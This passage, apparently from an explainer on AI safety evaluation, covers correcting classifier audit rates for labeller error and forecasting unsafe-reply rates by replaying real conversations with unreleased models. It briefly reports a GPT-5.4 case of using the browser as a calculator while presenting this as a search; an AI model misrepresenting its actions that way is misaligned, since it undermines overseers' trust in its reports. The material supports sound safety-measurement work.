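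Experts could check all the marked messages, which is far less work than reading 10 million. But they wouldn't see the misses that the labeller overlooked. If the labeller and the filter fail on the same disguises, the audit will leave out the inputs that matter most.

A standard formula corrects the total without identifying the individual errors. If the labeller marks a share p of messages, catches a share r of violations and wrongly marks a share f of harmless messages, the true share is

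(p − f) / (r − f).

With p = 0.2%, f = 0.1% and r = 90%, the corrected rate is 0.11%. If f is really 0.15%, the corrected rate is only 0.056%. Telling these two values of f apart takes tens of thousands of expert labels on harmless messages. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring f and r on a subsample drawn in the same way as the audit, since a convenient test set may contain easier cases. In their experience, most false positives are borderline material, so part of the measured error is disagreement over what the policy covers.

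Label errors also affect the choose-then-test design. If 3 of the 100 inputs labeled harmful are actually harmless and score low, they count as misses, so a filter with no real misses gets an upper limit of 7.6%.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how to test an unreleased model on real traffic by replaying recent conversations and having the model write the last reply. The forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol came from such a replay.

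To check how faithful the replay is, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with its real replies. The median error was a factor of 1.2. Forecasts for new models are harder because users' requests change too. In earlier tests on GPT-5-series models, the median forecast error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

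*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, supports using random traffic over hand-picked difficult cases. Among categories of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay of random traffic predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of challenging prompts. But overall, the replay was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was also less accurate with older conversations, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

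This method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, estimates how often a model's replies are unsafe, not a classifier's miss rate. An estimate of 8.6 unsafe replies per 100,000 would be the same whether a filter caught 99% of them or none.

The replayed replies could still supply test cases for a filter that screens outputs. At a rate of 8.6 per 100,000, a million replays would produce about 86 replies that violate the harassment policy. Experts could confirm the violations, and the developer could count how many score below the filter's threshold. The sample would omit any unsafe replies that the automatic grader missed, so the experts would also need to check some of the replies it passed.

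Replays also produce too few examples of rarer harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. Williams and colleagues propose replaying suspicious conversations more often and correcting for the extra sampling afterwards, as with audits.
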